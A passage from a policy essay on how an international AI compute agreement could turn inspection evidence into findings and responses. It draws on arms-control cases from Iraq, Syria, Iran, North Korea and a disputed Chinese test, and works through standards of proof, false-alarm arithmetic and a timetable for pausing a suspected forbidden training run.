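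Different guesses would change the figures more than the ranking of the teams. If only 10 per cent of lent experts passed on a secret, a team with six of them would still have a 47 per cent chance of a leak, about twice the mixed team's 23 per cent. The mixed team looks best for a dispute like this one, but its chance of losing a valuable secret is high enough that the host would want its most sensitive records behind an information barrier. For routine visits, where there is less to explain, the body's own employees should be good enough, especially if the agreement limits refusals by speciality. An automated reader could also go through the repair records first, so that the engineers need to see less.

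If two or three such engineers are enough for a visit, a few dozen could cover inspections worldwide. Paying forty of them a million dollars each would cost $40 million a year. Colleagues on ordinary salaries would resent this, and the finance committee would probably object even more strongly, but outbidding the AI companies for the entire inspectorate would be a bigger problem.

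## From evidence to a finding and a response

Inspectors return from a disputed data centre with meter readings and interview notes, and they may disagree about what these show. Governments need a more definite finding before they act, and the accused government will contest any finding. Arms control bodies have procedures for turning such evidence into a finding, but these have often taken years, while a forbidden training run can be over in a month.

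### The usual sequence

An anomaly is any result that doesn't fit the declaration, such as a missing chip or a day of computing that nobody can account for. The body first asks the state for an explanation. This resolves many anomalies, because clerks mistype numbers and machines break. If the explanation doesn't convince the experts, they ask for more access, which may mean records, samples, interviews or a second visit. They then write a finding of fact, which sets out what happened and how confident they are. Governments judge whether the facts amount to a breach and choose a response.

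Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the non-compliance at once and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that this process is automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" throughout.

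In practice, people use discretion at every step. The Director General largely decides what to bring to the Board, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The Board is a political body, and the Statute neither defines non-compliance nor gives criteria for finding it, as the Arms Control Association notes elsewhere. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counted six states that the IAEA had reported by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He takes non-compliance to mean a serious breach and is surprised that there is no agreed definition. Without one, the Board can treat Romania, whose new government admitted to an experiment under the old dictatorship, differently from North Korea, but an accused state can also complain that the Board made up the offence as it went along.

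### How much proof is enough

The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some bodies use "reasonable grounds to believe", which is generally a lower standard. It requires enough reliable evidence for a careful person to believe the claim, even if some doubt remains. The Security Council used this phrase in its 2015 endorsement of the nuclear deal with Iran, to tell the IAEA's Director General when to report a concern (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of many criminal courts, would suit arms control badly because the accused state controls most of the evidence.

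The IAEA's standard agreement deals with that problem in two ways. Inspectors look for nuclear material diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they don't have to find a bomb. The Board can also report a state if the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without definitive proof. But he adds that the Board can't treat every unknown purpose as a weapons programme, and that the agency has to investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. A compute agreement should copy this arrangement, because otherwise a government that wiped its logs and kept inspectors out would be safer than one that cooperated.

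Experts also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose they check 1,000 data centres, of which 2 per cent are in breach. Their test detects 95 per cent of the breaches and gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of the sites that comply. It will catch 19 of the 20 guilty sites, but it will also raise an alarm at about 10 of the 980 innocent ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.66

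or 66 per cent. The test is wrong about only one innocent site in a hundred, yet a third of its accusations are false. If only 0.2 per cent of sites were in breach, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to 16 per cent.

Testing more often makes this worse. An innocent site that faces the same test every month has an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking each alarm with a different kind of test helps. If the second test has the same error rates as the first but errs for unrelated reasons, it will confirm 18 of the 19 real alarms and almost none of the false ones, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises above 99 per cent. If both tests rely on the same faulty records, and the second confirms half of the false alarms as a result, that chance is only 79 per cent.

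An alarm with a 66 per cent chance of being real meets the balance of probabilities. Whether that is enough depends on what governments mean to do about it. Let p be the chance that the breach is real, L the harm done by acting against an innocent state, and M the harm done by ignoring a real breach. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L, or

p > L ÷ (L + M)

To justify a response, the probability of a violation, p, has to exceed 91 per cent if wrongful action would do ten times as much harm as inaction, but only 9 per cent if it would do a tenth as much. A 66 per cent chance of a violation could justify switching off some chips for a fortnight, but not bombing the building. An agreement with only one standard of proof will set it too high for small responses or too low for large ones.

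### Four cases

| Case | What the experts found | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC in Iraq, 2002–03 | No stocks of banned weapons, some missiles with too long a range, and many unanswered questions | The American and British governments | Invasion |
| The OPCW and the UN in Syria, 2014–23 | Chemical attacks by the Syrian government and by Islamic State | Experts on responsibility, member states on penalties | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW, and Russia closed the joint UN mechanism |
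| The IAEA in Iran, 2019–26 | Undeclared nuclear material and activities, then a stockpile that nobody could verify | The IAEA's Board, by majority vote | Referral to a divided Security Council |
| The UN panel on North Korea, 2009–24 | Smuggling, arms sales and theft by hackers | The Security Council | A Russian veto, and a replacement outside the UN |

#### Iraq

UNMOVIC had the difficult job of reporting that it had found little. In less than four months it made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no banned weapons beyond a small number of empty chemical munitions. But it had an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. The 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Hans Blix told the Security Council that the agent was unaccounted for, and later warned against concluding from this that it still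 existed.

American and British leaders mostly did conclude that. After the invasion, American searchers found no such stocks and decided that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. A gap in the accounts is a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence of a hidden arsenal, and the same would be true of a gap in a register of chips.

UNMOVIC did better when the limit was a number. Iraq was not allowed to have missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its Al Samoud 2 had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Blix called in missile specialists from several countries, who agreed that the design broke the limit. He ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it had crushed about 70 of them by the time the inspectors left. On 7 March 2003 Blix said that the remaining work would take months. He left the Council to judge whether Iraq was in "material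 breach", the legally important phrase, and this was the proper division of labour. But the United States and Britain, which couldn't get the Council's approval for war, made that judgement themselves and invaded two weeks later.

#### Syria

The OPCW's first fact-finding missions in Syria could say whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to name those responsible. It graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and named nobody when the evidence was insufficient. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and an April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two mustard agent attacks.

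Russia rejected the findings against its ally Syria and vetoed renewal of the mechanism three times in the autumn of 2017. After a vote of its members in 2018, the OPCW formed its own team to identify attackers. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

The hardest dispute was within the OPCW itself. On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, near Damascus. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used, and linked it to two cylinders found in apartment buildings. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked on the case, had calculated that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the government's side had aircraft, so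 placement by hand would have pointed to a staged attack. A second inspector complained that managers had rewritten an early draft of the report and removed doubts about whether chlorine had killed the victims.

Both men's objections became public through leaks, and Russia used them to its advantage. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that the two had broken confidentiality rules, had limited roles in the investigation, and had not been involved in most of the later analysis. Henderson disputes that account of his role. In January 2023, after considering the theory that the attack was staged, the OPCW team responsible for identifying the perpetrators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

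The later team had far more evidence than the dissenters and was probably right, but the organisation still handled the disagreement badly. If it had published Henderson's calculation and its reasons for rejecting it in 2019, engineers elsewhere could have compared the two, and the leak would have mattered much less. A verification body should let any expert who worked on a case attach a signed dissent to the report, with confidential data removed, and should have to answer it in the same document.

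#### Iran

IAEA inspectors found traces of processed uranium at undeclared locations in Iran and spent about six years asking Iran to explain them. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board requested a full assessment, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The agency concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency couldn't determine whether that material was still outside inspection.

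On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025)). The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure to cooperate, which was much easier to establish than an intention to build a bomb. It separately notes that the agency couldn't verify that there had been no diversion of nuclear material. The Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council.

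Iran contested the evidence in writing. It claimed to have new clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites, and it argued that the NPT doesn't forbid enriching uranium to 60 per cent. DW reported that Iran also responded to the vote by announcing another enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, so the resolution alone doesn't explain it. Still, a state that expects to be bombed after a finding has little reason to help inspectors reach one.

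Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran by letter that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place (IAEA, 2026). The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. By then the most urgent question was Iran's pre-attack stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, rather than the old traces. That stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

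Russia and China voted against the referral. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that they and Iran said it lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia and China can veto any sanctions. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), the analyst Ali Vaez called the vote "an exercise in futility". A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions because Russia and China were then willing to accept them.

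The agency now knows considerably less about Iran's uranium than it did on the day of the finding. In November it still could not rule out diversion (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

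#### North Korea

The UN sanctions panel on North Korea had eight experts, one from each permanent member of the Security Council and three from other countries. It worked from shipping records, satellite images and tips from governments. Its last report, in March 2024, listed 58 suspected cyberattacks that had earned North Korea about 3 billion dollars in seven years.

The panel did not declare breaches in a legal sense or punish anyone. It reported to a committee of the Council that made decisions by consensus, so China and Russia could always prevent action. It also faced pressure over the wording of its reports. In 2018 the American ambassador accused Russia of making the panel remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

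Russia later began buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, a trade that the panel was investigating. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed a month later, although the sanctions it had monitored stayed in force.

That October eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, was about military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The new team can write more frankly because it has no Russian or Chinese member, but that also makes it easy for Moscow and Beijing to ignore. A compute agreement could avoid the panel's fate fairly easily by giving its experts a mandate that continues until a large majority votes to end it. If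 the mandate lapsed without unanimous renewal, any violator with a veto could end the investigation.

### A tremor in western China

On 6 February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The test ban treaty isn't in force, but its organisation already runs most of the planned monitoring network. The organisation's head replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). He wrote that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above, and that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test.

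Eleven days later another American official gave an exact time and a magnitude of 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

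The two statements are compatible, because an event too small to identify is neither evidence of a test nor evidence against one. A hasty reader could still take the first as clearing China and the second as withdrawing that conclusion. The second is the better model for experts because it reports what the sensors recorded and explains how little that settles.

The tremor's size could not settle the question. By a common rule of thumb for hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 5 tonnes. NDTV reported DiNanno's claim that China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", which normally means setting it off in a large underground cavity. That can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the same tremor could in principle have come from an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes. The tremor could also have had a natural cause. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that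 the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test. China denied the charge and called it a pretext for American testing.

The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site only once it is in force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. A compute inspectorate will face accusations like this one from national intelligence services. It should therefore publish, before any dispute begins, the smallest hidden training run that its instruments could reliably detect at each kind of site. If that is 10^25 FLOP, finding nothing is useful evidence against a run of 10^26 FLOP but almost no evidence against a run of 10^24 FLOP.

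### Should experts declare a breach?

One argument for letting experts declare a breach is speed. The IAEA's Board took almost fifteen months to send on a finding it had already made, while Iran's uranium went unchecked. Governments may also ignore a breach for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a trade deal or an alliance. If experts could declare a breach, governments would lose that option, and a potential violator couldn't rely on friendly governments to overlook what it did.

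However, deciding that a breach is serious requires judging the purpose of the agreement and the intentions of a state, and engineers are no better at that than diplomats. Governments would also fight harder over who the experts were if they made this decision. And if a finding could start a war, the experts might demand near certainty before writing anything, or come under enormous pressure to supply it. Avoiding accusations does not always protect experts, though. Russia closed the North Korea panel even though it only described what it saw.

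A numerical limit makes the choice easier than it was for Iran. Experts can report that a run used at least 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP without judging motives, just as Blix's specialists could say that a missile flew too far. They should have full authority to publish that figure, and nobody should be able to vote on it. Governments would then decide whether the excess was an accident and how to respond. They could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to do so publicly, after the figure had been published.

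Automatic triggers would go further and attach a consequence to the finding in advance. The 2015 Iran deal had something close to one. Any of the other parties could complain of serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and that November Britain's ambassador, Kitsell (2025), told the IAEA's Board that the Council had reimposed six resolutions. The trigger got around the veto but couldn't make other states respect the outcome. Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran went on refusing access and, after another critical resolution, cancelled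 an agreement on resuming inspections.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* suggests a milder kind of automatic trigger. The Security Council would adopt general resolutions in advance, giving the IAEA wider rights of access only in states it later found in non-compliance. Automatic triggers seem right for measures such as wider access and a temporary halt, which do limited damage if the alarm was false and which governments are most tempted to delay. Sanctions and harsher measures should require a decision by people who can weigh the circumstances and answer for the result.

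### Deciding on a suspected training run

In War on the Rocks, Daley imagines a US-China agreement with a jointly controlled technical secretariat that requests managed access when evidence suggests a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens next. That is sensible, but it leaves open who decides in a particular case, and how fast.

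Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a site with 100,000 chips has declared that it only answers users' questions. Sensors suggest that it has been training a model for ten days. At the speed assumed throughout, the site performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it may have used 3.5 × 10^25 already and would pass the limit in 19 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days just to answer a request for clarification. A faster timetable might look like this:

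| Day | Step | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The operator explains the alarm and preserves its logs | Experts on duty | One unexplained alarm |
| 3 | Inspectors visit | Head of the verification body | No convincing explanation |
| 5 | Inspectors have the suspect chips switched off and sealed for 14 days | Five experts, by majority | Reasonable grounds, from two independent kinds of evidence |
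| 12 | The body publishes a finding of fact, with any dissents and the state's reply | The same five experts | More likely than not |
| 19 | A technical review ends, and the chips restart or stay sealed | Three new experts | More likely than not |
| 26 | Governments decide whether there was a breach and how to respond | A council, without the accused state's vote | For serious penalties, well above even odds |

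The chips would stop on the fifteenth day of the suspected run, about halfway to the limit. A false alarm would be expensive but bearable. If 100,000 chips cost 3 billion dollars and last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about 29 million dollars of their value, plus whatever business the company loses. The parties could set up a fund to compensate operators who turned out to be innocent. The fund would make experts more willing to order a pause and governments more willing to accept one.

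The two kinds of evidence on day 5 could be power recordings and network traffic, or an engineer's documents and what inspectors saw on the visit. Intelligence from the rival government shouldn't count towards the finding unless the experts can check it themselves and show the accused state enough of it to let it reply. Otherwise the dispute will resemble the one over the 9M729 missile.

The state should have several ways to contest the finding. The simplest is to prove what the chips were doing by letting inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on a trusted cluster. It could also challenge the instruments, using a duplicate sensor that both sides had sealed in advance. If it still disagreed with the finding, three engineers who had not worked on the case would review the evidence within a week. Each government would choose one, and the third would be drawn by lot from a list that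 both had accepted. The reviewers could uphold the finding, correct the figures or withdraw it. The chips should stay off during an appeal, because otherwise every violator would appeal.

A court could, however, hear disputes about what the agreement means. Under the IAEA's Statute, unsettled disputes over its interpretation go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. Such cases can take years, so the court's ruling would guide later disputes rather than the current one.

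If the state refused entry on day 3, the experts would wait three more days and then report that they could not verify compliance. Governments could treat that as a breach in itself, as the IAEA's Board can. An honest state might refuse for military reasons, so it should be able to offer other evidence first, but it couldn't keep refusing without consequences.

The last row of the table has a serious weakness if the United States and China are the only parties. The accuser would decide alone if the accused state could not vote, and the two would deadlock, as the joint commissions did, if it could. Each government would in practice judge for itself, using the experts' finding as a common record. The obvious response would be for the other side to suspend its own limit to a similar extent. That would be proportionate, but it would lead to a second forbidden training run, and a government that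 was tired of the agreement might welcome a finding against its rival. A council with a dozen members could much more easily choose another response, such as extra inspections, a smaller allowance for the violator's next runs, or a halt to its chip imports.

None of this is fast enough for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The same site could exceed that limit in seven hours, before the experts on duty had reviewed the operator's first reply. Only a switch in the hardware could react in time, and at the false alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment it would repeatedly shut down compliant sites. The response would therefore have to deal with the finished model. Inspectors could order the operator to keep it on the site, identify it by its hash and not use it, but they couldn't prove that nobody had already made a copy. An agreement with such a low limit would do better to rely on small, poorly connected pods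 of chips, which would give the experts time to assess the evidence.
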